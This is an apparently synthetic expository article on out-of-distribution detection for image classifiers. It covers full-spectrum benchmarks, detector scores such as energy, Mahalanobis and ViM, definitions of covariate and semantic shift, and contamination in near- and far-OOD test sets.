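# Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection

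## Classifiers that can decline to answer

Full-spectrum out-of-distribution detection is a test for image classifiers that can decline to answer. The classifier receives images of the classes it learned, some of them altered in appearance, mixed with images of classes it never learned. It should correctly label every image of a known class, altered or not, and decline to label the rest. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced the test.

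Refusal matters because developers usually train classifiers on the assumption that every image the model will receive belongs to one of its training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the closed-world assumption. It fails in use. A diagnostic system will receive cases of diseases that were absent from its training data, and if it cannot flag them, it will report a familiar disease instead. A driving system will encounter scenes unlike any in its training data, and it should then hand control to a human.

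A classifier trained on sharp photographs of dogs and cars might receive four images: a sharp photograph of a dog, a blurred photograph of a dog, a photograph of a wolf and a scanned page of text. The sharp dog photograph is in-distribution (ID) because it belongs to a known class and looks like the training data. The blurred one has a covariate shift, a change in how an image looks that doesn't change its class. The wolf and the page are out-of-distribution (OOD) because they belong to neither class, though the wolf is much easier to mistake for a dog. A good system labels both dog photographs "dog" and declines to classify the wolf and the page.

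### From pixels to a label

Most of a neural classifier's layers serve to turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which record whatever patterns training has made useful. ResNet-18, a common small network, ends with 512 of them. A final layer then computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

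$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $x$. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

This procedure cannot output "none of these". The probabilities of dog and car add up to one even for the page of text, so at least one of them must be a half or more. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so if both logits fall by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same even though the evidence for both classes has weakened. As a result, a classifier can assign high confidence to an input that belongs to none of its classes. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that confidently labels a crab "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified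 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the digit it chose received an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

### Refusing below a threshold

To let a classifier refuse, developers add a detector score $S(x)$, computed for each image, and a threshold $\lambda$. The system answers if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and refuses otherwise. A refused image can go to a person. Developers normally choose $\lambda$ using only known images, so that a high share of these, typically 95%, pass. All the scores described here are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

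Researchers judge a score mainly by two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD image. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the system wrongly accepts and labels when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images.

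Sign conventions for the score differ between papers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark of about forty methods, uses a score that rises with strangeness and treats OOD images as the positive class. Reversing both the score and the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged but changes what FPR95 measures. Under this convention, FPR95 is the share of known images refused when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones.

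### Scores computed from the logits

The oldest standard score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p(y=k \mid x)$, which is the probability of the class the model predicts. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it for detecting both unfamiliar inputs and the model's mistakes on familiar ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". MSP ranks images fairly well, although the probability by itself is a poor measure of confidence. It separated the noise in the earlier experiment from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the real digits tended to receive even higher probabilities.

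When a classifier has many similar classes, MSP can be low even for a familiar image. If the dog class were split into fifty breeds, for example, the classifier might divide its probability for a clear image of a dog among five of them. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed the max-logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$, which skips the softmax. Replacing MSP with max-logit raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten distinct classes, but from 76.0% to 85.8% with a classifier for the 365 scene types of Places365.

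The energy score uses all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an image as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

and use $-E(x)$ as the score, so that known images score higher. Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of the training data, which gives some reason to expect higher energy elsewhere. In their illustration a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number receive softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which no sensible threshold would separate, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, energy cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.04% to 33.01%. AUROC moved much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on a dataset of textures it actually fell.

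The three scores are closely related, since the logarithm of MSP equals the max-logit minus the negative energy. Both quantities tend to be high for known images, so the subtraction discards much of what separates known from unknown. Invented logits for the dog-and-car classifier make the difference visible:

| Image | Dog logit | Car logit | MSP | Max-logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
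| Clear dog | 9 | 1 | 0.9997 | 9 | 9.00 |
| Blurred dog | 5 | 1 | 0.982 | 5 | 5.02 |
| Wolf | 6 | 0 | 0.998 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Page of text | −3 | 1 | 0.982 | 1 | 1.02 |

The blurred dog and the page of text have the same MSP because the largest logit leads by four in both cases. Their max-logit and energy scores differ clearly. None of the three scores ranks the blurred dog above the wolf.

Two later methods keep the energy score but alter the features before the final layer turns them into logits. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) clips every feature at a ceiling $c$, replacing $h$ with $\min(h, c)$, because OOD images tend to produce a few abnormally large features that inflate the logits. Sun, Guo and Li prefer a ceiling at the 90th percentile of feature values on ID data. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, clipping lowered average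 FPR95 across four OOD datasets from 58.41% to 31.43%. It also lowered classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a system can avoid that loss by choosing labels from the unclipped features.

ASH, introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), instead removes features by setting the lowest values to zero, often as many as 90% of them. It then leaves the rest unchanged, sets them all to one constant value or scales them up. The method needs no statistics from the training data. On the ImageNet test just described, the version with scaling reached an average FPR95 of 22.80%, compared with 50.32% for removal alone, so most of the gain seems to come from the scaling. It is less clear why such a crude method works so well.

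### Scores computed from the features

Other detectors ask how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis score, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which describes how features spread around those averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

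$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, this plain form detected 54.51% of house-number images, against 32.47% for MSP. Lee and colleagues raised the figure to 96.42% by adding a small perturbation to each input and combining scores from several layers, so their headline results come from a more elaborate detector than the formula alone. In the ImageNet comparison that Djurisic and colleagues report, however, the Mahalanobis score averages an AUROC of 55.47% with a ResNet-50, barely above chance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the large number of classes, which makes the estimates used in the formula less reliable.

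Those estimates assume that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption statistically and found that it did not hold for the features they examined. Their k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score does not need it. The method scales each feature vector to length one, measures its distance to every stored training vector and uses the negative distance to the $k$-th closest as the score, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 29.15%, against 37.94% for the Mahalanobis score on the same network. The drawback is that the system must store the features of its training images.

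Distances of this kind ignore the final layer's weights, while scores from the logits lose whatever that layer discards. The loss can be large: the dog-and-car classifier might squeeze 512 features into two logits, and a great many changes to the features would leave both logits exactly as they were. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two sources. Wang and colleagues first find the directions in which the training features vary most. For a new image they take the part of its feature vector that lies outside those directions, the residual $r(x)$, and multiply its length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that over the training images the result is on average as large as the largest real logit. This number becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class, "unknown", and the softmax probability of that class is the ViM score:

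$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)} + e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}$$

A high ViM score indicates an unknown image. ViM ranks images in the same order as $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert + E(x)$, so it is in effect the energy score with a penalty for unusual features. With BiT, a large image network, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.91% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.62% for the best competing score.

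Newer scores do not always beat older ones. Zhang and colleagues ran all of these methods under one protocol and found no consistent winner. On the easier of their two groups of OOD images, ASH reached an AUROC of 95.74%, against 85.23% for MSP, when the classifier was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but only 78.49%, against 90.73% for MSP, when it was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the older ViM, Mahalanobis, KNN, energy and max-logit scores as baselines.

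### Two research traditions and one test

The four images relate to two lines of research that were largely separate for years. Research on OOD generalisation aims to keep models working when appearance changes. Researchers blur, corrupt or restyle images of known classes and measure how many the model still labels correctly, so their tests would include the blurred dog but not the wolf. In OOD detection, the aim is for models to notice classes they never learned, and researchers measure how well a score separates the wolf and the page from the clear dog. Yang and colleagues found that existing detection research either left images like the blurred dog out of the test or treated them as OOD, which in their view contradicts the basic aim of generalising beyond the training data. Full-spectrum detection tests both abilities together by counting the blurred dog as a known input that the detector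 should accept.

Zhang and colleagues adopted this rule for ImageNet, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports full-spectrum results alongside the usual ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, however, includes corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures among the inputs a detector should catch.

The choice of rule changes a detector's AUROC even in the toy example. If the clear dog is the only known image in the test, the energy score ranks it above both the wolf and the page, so the AUROC is 100%. If the blurred dog also counts as known, there are four pairs to compare, and the score gets one of them wrong, since the wolf's 6.00 exceeds the blurred dog's 5.02. The AUROC drops to 75%. No threshold then handles all four images correctly, because any value low enough to admit the blurred dog also admits the wolf.

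## Covariate shift and semantic shift

The blurred dog and the wolf both differ from the training data, and both differences are changes in a probability distribution. Let $p_{tr}(x,y)$ be the distribution that supplies the training images $x$ and their labels $y$, and $p_{te}(x,y)$ the distribution that the classifier meets in use. Each splits into two factors, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. The factor $p(x)$ describes which images occur and how often, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which label is right for a given image. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define covariate shift as a change in the first factor only:

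$$p_{tr}(x) \neq p_{te}(x), \qquad p_{tr}(y \mid x) = p_{te}(y \mid x)$$

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. Semantic shift means that the test labels $Y_{te}$ and the training labels $Y_{tr}$ have no member in common:

$$Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$$

Blurring photographs is a covariate shift because it changes the distribution of images but not their correct labels. A blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog". If the label "wolf" had probability zero during training, a photograph of a wolf is an example of semantic shift.

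On its own, the formula for covariate shift would also count new classes as covariate shift. If the right label for any photograph of a wolf is "wolf", adding wolves to the test changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky exclude this case by restricting covariate shift to examples of the training classes. The formula also fails for an image that never occurs in the training distribution, because $p_{tr}(y \mid x)$ is defined by dividing by $p_{tr}(x)$, which is zero for that image. Saying that the label has not changed therefore requires a labelling rule that doesn't depend on the training data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes this rule explicit by defining labels as a function of the image alone, which may stand for human labellers.

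Covariate-shifted ID (csID) images come from a distribution with $p(x) \neq p_{tr}(x)$, but the same labelling rule assigns them only labels in $Y_{tr}$. Under this definition, a test set with twice the proportion of dogs as the training set would also qualify, but researchers usually use the term for changes in appearance.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid conditional probabilities. They treat an image as the product of its content $s$ and its appearance $c$, with the label depending only on content:

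$$x = f(s,c), \qquad y = g(s)$$

Covariate shift combines familiar content with an appearance outside the training range, and semantic shift does the reverse. The distinction depends on what one counts as content. ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the 1,000 ImageNet classes come, has labels such as "beach" and "snow" that would be background in another dataset. Long and colleagues count them as content and limit appearance to style, lighting and image processing. For medical images, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts the imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and group of subjects as covariates.

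*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tries to distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift using the pixels. It separates an image's coarse structure (low frequencies) from its fine detail (high frequencies), and defines covariate shift as a change in the detail that accompanies a given coarse structure. This definition fits blur well but not darkness, because a photograph of a dog at night has different coarse brightness and would seem to count as a semantic shift.

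### Three meanings of "in-distribution"

An image can count as in-distribution (ID) because of its label, because similar images are common in the training distribution, or because it comes from the same dataset. If the training classes include dogs but not wolves, a sharp photo of a dog from the training source is ID by all three criteria, and a photo of a wolf is usually out-of-distribution by all three. The criteria give conflicting results for many less clear-cut images.

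| Image | By label | By density of inputs | By dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog from the training source | ID | ID | ID |
| Sharp dog from another dataset | ID | ID if the datasets look alike | OOD |
| Blurred dog | ID | OOD if the blur is rare in training | Depends on the dataset that holds it |
| Wolf from another dataset | OOD | OOD if nothing like it occurs in training | OOD |

Zhang and colleagues define ID and OOD by label, so they count csID images as ID. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines OOD as everything outside the set of ID inputs and lists covariate shift as one kind of OOD. Some papers use both definitions. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) first defines OOD data by labels outside the training set, then describes the detector's task as deciding whether an image comes from the ID or the OOD distribution of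 inputs. These two descriptions are equivalent only if the test contains no csID images.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for using density. It proves that if OOD images are spread uniformly over the input space, ranking images by ID density alone achieves the highest possible AUROC. This is because the best ranking always follows the ratio $p_{ID}(x)/p_{OOD}(x)$, and a uniform distribution makes the denominator constant. But $p_{ID}$ has to describe all the images that the test counts as ID. In a full-spectrum test these include the csID images, so a detector that has learned only the density of the training data is no longer optimal, even in theory. The same paper describes the Mahalanobis, energy and KNN scores as approximate density estimators. Full-spectrum detection therefore uses labels to evaluate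 detectors that mostly respond to something closer to density.

The terminology is just as unsettled. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) uses "covariate-shifted OOD" for noisy or corrupted images of known classes, which full-spectrum papers call csID. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses the same phrase for images of unknown classes whose appearance has also changed, and uses csID only when the classes are known. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), a car in snow is OOD data that the model should still label "car", while a deer is "semantic OOD" data that it should reject. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts any change in the joint distribution as OOD, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and calls semantic shift "concept shift".

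Some of these differences in terminology reflect disagreement about what a detector should do. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shifts because networks can become unreliable under them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, each with its own detector, so that a driving system could report "unknown object" for a bicycle and "unfamiliar conditions" at night. A reader who sees the phrase "covariate OOD" should therefore check whether the class is known and whether the model is meant to answer or to refuse.

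### Sorting test images by class

Until about 2021, researchers commonly built tests by taking one dataset as ID and all others as OOD. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this rewards detectors for distinguishing CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs. In one popular test, CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset and the OOD images come from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class, and Tiny-ImageNet has golden retrievers, Chihuahuas and four other breeds, so a detector that accepted a golden retriever as a dog was marked wrong.

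Yang, Wang and colleagues re-sorted the test images by what they show. They first moved whole classes to ID, such as the six dog breeds and three kinds of cat. Then they looked in other classes for individual images that contained a known object. Of the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet test images, 1,207 became ID, as did 1,305 of 36,500 images from the scene dataset Places365.

Published detectors did much worse as a result. On the Tiny-ImageNet test, the energy score's FPR95 rose from 1.56% to 50.6%, and ODIN's rose from 0.46% to 55.0%. ODIN is a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input. Yang, Wang and colleagues concluded that the detectors had been responding to small differences between data sources.

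A simple calculation supports this reading. After the change, 11,207 images count as ID, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them rejects about 560. Suppose a detector recognises only the dataset and ranks every CIFAR-10 image above every Tiny-ImageNet image. All the rejected ID images then come from the 1,207 relabelled ones, so the detector still accepts about 647 of these, or 54%. If it cannot tell them from the other Tiny-ImageNet images, it will accept about 54% of those too, which is close to the rates for the energy score and ODIN.

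The AUROC figures are harder to explain. ODIN fell from 99.8% to 88.8%, although about 89% of the ID images were still CIFAR-10 images, which it had separated almost perfectly from Tiny-ImageNet. Even if ODIN had ranked every relabelled image below every unknown one, its AUROC should have been about 89.0%. The images therefore probably differed between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues mention an older resized version of Tiny-ImageNet whose visible artefacts make detection trivial, which may partly explain the difference.

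Yang, Wang and colleagues also proposed a method that trains a network on labelled CIFAR-10 images and unlabelled Tiny-ImageNet images, some of which show known classes. The method repeatedly groups all the images by their features. If more than 80% of a group carries one known label, the unlabelled images in that group receive the label too, and the network is trained to make uncertain predictions for the rest. The method's average FPR95 over six test datasets was 36.22%, against 50.03% for the energy score.

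In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) lowered this to 13.06%, mainly by not classifying every unlabelled image. Their method treats an image as known if its negative energy is higher than that of 90% of the labelled images, as unknown if it falls in the range of the lowest 30%, and discards everything in between. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, FPR95 was still 60.37%. Both methods have an advantage over post-hoc detectors because their unlabelled training images come from Tiny-ImageNet, which also supplies one of the test sets.

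Semantically coherent detection counts a sharp photograph of a dog from another dataset as in-distribution if dogs are a training class. It didn't cover blurred dogs, because Yang, Wang and colleagues kept only real photographs whose covariate shift they considered negligible. Two of them, Jingkang Yang and Ziwei Liu, later co-wrote "Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection", which applies the same rule to images whose appearance has obviously changed.

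### A formal definition and corrupted images

Zhang and colleagues noticed that existing work, including theoretical papers, had not defined an OOD distribution precisely, and they proposed a definition of their own. Under their Definition 1, a distribution $D_{OOD}$ is out-of-distribution with respect to $D_{ID}$ if for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there is a region $R$ of image-label pairs such that

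$$\iint_R p_{OOD}(x,y)\,dx\,dy > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \iint_R p_{ID}(x,y)\,dx\,dy < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } \varepsilon > 0$$

A non-negative quantity smaller than every positive number is zero, so the definition requires practically all of the OOD distribution to lie where the ID distribution has zero probability. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car image paired with the label "car", which never occurs in a dataset of animals.

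New classes always satisfy the definition. Let $R$ contain every pair whose label is not a training class. Then $R$ contains the whole OOD distribution and none of the ID distribution, so wolves are OOD for the dog-and-car classifier no matter how much they look like dogs.

Corrupted images of known classes are less simple. Zhang and colleagues call them ID but do not apply Definition 1 to them, so the following reasoning is an inference from the definition's wording. If the corrupted images are photographs of dogs with heavy noise in every pixel, the label "dog" cannot separate the two distributions because it is also common in the training data. The region therefore has to depend on the pixels. If no photograph from the training source exceeds a certain level of noise and all the corrupted ones do, the region of images above that level contains all the corrupted dogs and has zero ID probability.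 The corrupted dogs are then OOD under Definition 1, which contradicts the paper's classification of them as ID.

The corrupted dogs are no longer OOD if we assume instead that a camera can produce any level of noise, however rarely. Every region that holds some share of the corrupted dogs then also has a nonzero ID probability, even if it is only one in a trillion. Wolves are still OOD because of their label. Whether the corrupted dogs are OOD therefore depends on whether a probability is zero or just very small, which no finite collection of photographs can determine.

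Whether a test set counts as OOD also depends on how the images are grouped. Zhang and colleagues draw their corrupted test images evenly from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Suppose that images at the mildest level, a fifth of the total, could pass for ordinary imperfect photographs. Then no region with zero ID probability can hold more than about four fifths of the test set. The condition fails for $\delta = 0.9$, so the set as a whole is not OOD, although its most heavily corrupted images would be if they formed a separate set. Definition 1 applies to distributions, so it does not determine whether a single image is OOD, which is what a detector has to judge.

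The explanation that accompanies the definition is also closer to a criterion based on density than to one based on labels. Zhang and colleagues compare the definition with an earlier description of OOD data as "test samples to which the model cannot generalize", and badly corrupted dogs may well fit that description. A definition that matched their benchmark would make $R$ depend only on the label, which would turn Definition 1 back into the condition for semantic shift. Their experiments follow this simpler rule, so the problem with the definition does not affect the results.

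### When the class is unclear

The label rule works only if it is clear what each label covers. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that then receives a cat. The labels "cat" and "dog" differ, so formally this is a semantic shift. But the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is only an unusual example of a known class. They call such a case a semantically-grounded covariate shift. The training images can't show which interpretation is correct, because both fit every training label. The same ambiguity applies to the wolf shown to the dog-and-car classifier.

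They solved this by removing the doubtful classes from their dataset. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. They found the nearest common ancestor of each pair of ImageNet classes, then widened each class to the broadest category that still separated it from the others. They did not allow anything inside a widened category to count as OOD. This works for a benchmark, where researchers can choose the images, but a deployed classifier will still receive images from the doubtful classes.

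With digits, the class is clear but the appearance changes drastically. MNIST contains handwritten digits, while SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. For a classifier trained on MNIST, Yang and colleagues count all 26,032 SVHN test images as csID in their full-spectrum benchmark because they show the same ten digits. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the same photographs are OOD by any of the three criteria. One could object that the MNIST classifier learned "handwritten seven" rather than "seven", since it was trained only on handwritten digits. Counting SVHN as csID depends on a broad reading of "seven", whereas calling the cat OOD depends on a narrow reading of "dog". The ordinary meanings of the two words justify this difference, but they are not part of the classifier's training data.

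A sketch of a dog falls between covariate shift and semantic shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky treat ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which consist of sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes, as covariate shift. That makes sense if the task is to name the depicted object. But a camera that counts stray dogs should not count a drawing of a dog on a poster, so for that task the drawing style is part of the content. Long and colleagues generated images in strong styles such as "papercut" and found that several detectors became better at rejecting unknown classes as the style became more extreme. They suspect that the style itself registered as unfamiliar content in the classifiers.

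Corruption can also destroy the class. With enough noise, no human could tell an image of a dog from an image of a wolf. A benchmark's makers will still label the noisy dog image "dog", because they know which file they corrupted. But *Domain Feature Collapse* considers only labels that can be derived from the image alone, and this image no longer has one. The probability that it shows a dog depends entirely on the proportion of dogs to wolves among the corrupted images the system receives. No detector can do well on such images except by luck, and the term csID describes the original images more than the corrupted ones. The label rule is reasonable only as long as people can still name the class.

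Two classes can look the same even in uncorrupted images. Violas and violins are practically indistinguishable in photographs unless they lie side by side. If only violins are in the training set, violas are OOD by label and under Definition 1, but a detector has only the pixels as input. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some benchmarks contain OOD images that are practically undetectable. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid such pairs, followed by a six-hour review of the images.

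In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long and colleagues compare deciding when an image is out-of-distribution to deciding how many grains can be taken from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, "African bush elephant" and "African elephant" are different labels for nearly the same content. They therefore measure how far an image has shifted. Their method learns to split the features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into one half that tracks content and another that tracks appearance. The distance to the nearest ImageNet image in the content half gives the degree of semantic shift, and the distance in the appearance half gives the degree of covariate shift. They use eight levels of each to divide ImageNet-21K into 64 groups.

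MSP reached an AUROC of 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the groups with larger semantic shifts. Long and colleagues attribute the gap to doubtful labels such as the two elephants. That is plausible, but images with larger semantic shifts should be easier to reject even if no label were in doubt, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

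## Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

Benchmarks usually sort unknown images into two groups. Near-OOD images are easy to mistake for the training data, as the wolf is for the dog-and-car classifier. Far-OOD images, such as the page of text, look nothing like the training data. Researchers report an AUROC for each group because an average over both could hide that a detector rejects pages of text but accepts wolves. Researchers disagree on how to decide which group a dataset belongs to.

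### Style, content and measured difficulty

In their 2022 full-spectrum benchmarks, Yang and colleagues separated near-OOD from far-OOD datasets largely by visual style. For a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the near-OOD datasets are notMNIST, which contains letters, and FashionMNIST, which contains clothes. Clothes have little in common with digits, but both datasets have a background similar to MNIST's. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST is far-OOD. CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of 100 other classes, is near-OOD for that classifier, but its corrupted version, CIFAR-100-C, is far-OOD, even though corrupted CIFAR-10 images still count as in-distribution.

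The CIFAR benchmarks in OpenOOD v1.5 separate near-OOD from far-OOD datasets by content. Datasets of distinct objects, such as bottles and apples, are near-OOD, while those of digits, textures and scenery are far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues expected far-OOD images to be easier to detect because they differ from CIFAR in both meaning and low-level image statistics. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, this was true for some detectors but not for some of the most common scores. MSP's AUROC was 80.27% on near-OOD images and 77.76% on far-OOD images, and the energy score showed a smaller gap in the same direction. ViM did better on far-OOD images, with 81.70% against 74.98% on near-OOD images.

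Zhang and colleagues found content too ambiguous to use for grouping OOD datasets on ImageNet, because the 1,000 classes are so diverse. Instead, they looked at how well detectors did on each dataset and put the difficult ones in the near-OOD group. They then noted that AUROC often differs greatly between the groups and concluded that the groups really do differ in difficulty. This is circular, because datasets sorted by AUROC will differ in AUROC whatever the cause. The gap is therefore not evidence that near-OOD images resemble ImageNet more closely.

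The near-OOD and far-OOD groups are still useful for comparing detectors because every detector is tested on the same images. However, not every method scores higher on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, a benchmark with 200 of the ImageNet classes and the same OOD datasets, RankFeat reached 56.92% on near-OOD images but 38.22% on far-OOD images, well below chance.

### The ImageNet test sets

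OpenOOD v1.5 uses five OOD datasets for ImageNet, and later work such as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Segmented Images and Cross-View Attention Fusion* (2026) follows its specifications. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced one of the five, NINCO, in *In or Out?* after finding that many of the existing datasets contained objects from ImageNet classes. They checked 400 random images from each dataset and left unclear cases out of the count. The last column of the table gives the share of images in which they found an object from an ImageNet class.

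| Dataset | Group | Images | Origin | Known object present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 49,000 | 980 classes of ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| NINCO | Near | 5,879 | 64 classes from several collections and websites | Removed by hand |
| iNaturalist | Far | 10,000 | 110 plant species from a nature-observation project | 2.5% |
| Textures | Far | 5,640 | Objects and surfaces showing 47 patterns | 25.6% |
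| OpenImage-O | Far | 17,632 | Test images of the Open Images collection | 4.9% |

SSB-hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which selects classes by their distance from ImageNet's classes in the WordNet tree, so there is some reason besides detector scores to call it near-OOD. NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects", and 35 of its 64 classes come from Species, a large collection of photographs of living things. The iNaturalist and Textures sets cover narrow domains, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky criticise them for lacking the variety a deployed classifier would meet. They also warn that NINCO and OpenImage-O were not collected the way ImageNet was, so a detector might exploit differences between the sources.

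### Known objects in supposedly unknown images

Some contamination comes from the class names. ImageNet-O, an older test set, has a class called "pastry dough", although ImageNet has a class called "dough". A detector that accepts a picture of pastry dough is marked wrong, as with the golden retrievers in Tiny-ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. In incidental contamination, the class is new but a known object also appears in the picture. For example, photographs of table knives often include a plate, and some "striped" images in Textures show zebras.

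These errors can penalise the better of two models. One photograph shows a flying fox, a bat that is not among ImageNet's classes, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as wrongly accepting an OOD image. The weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no known object. One could object that a model should reject a photograph of an unknown animal whatever is in the background, and the contamination figures would be lower under that rule.

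Contamination also limits a good detector's score. A detector that separates known from unknown objects perfectly, and treats the contaminated images like any other known images, would rank the 58.4% of SSB-hard images that are really unknown below every ID image but perform at chance on the other 41.6%. Its AUROC would be $0.584 + 0.416 \times 0.5$, or about 79%. The contamination estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which changes this result by only two or three. A detector could score higher only by mistakenly ranking the known objects in SSB-hard below those in ImageNet. Some of the difficulty that put SSB-hard in the near-OOD group may therefore come from mislabelled images.

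Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the FPR95 of a vision transformer on samples from four datasets before and after removing the contaminated images, and in some cases it fell by more than half. The Mahalanobis score improved more than MSP on every dataset, so contamination had also made the difference between the two detectors look smaller.

### Cleaning by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that no automatic filter can produce a dataset that is both clean and difficult, because the filter would already have to solve the detection problem. For NINCO, they first chose candidate classes using WordNet's definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. They excluded candidates that matched any of the names ImageNet gives a class. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class is called "orangutan", even though the scientific name listed with it refers only to the Bornean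 species. The northern elephant seal was acceptable because it is not a sea lion.

They then inspected every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five predictions shown beside it because 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind. They removed doubtful cases, images in which a known object was even partly visible, and images that did not show the new class, such as photographs of animal tracks. The predictions may have made them more likely to notice objects the transformer could recognise, but a person still made each decision.

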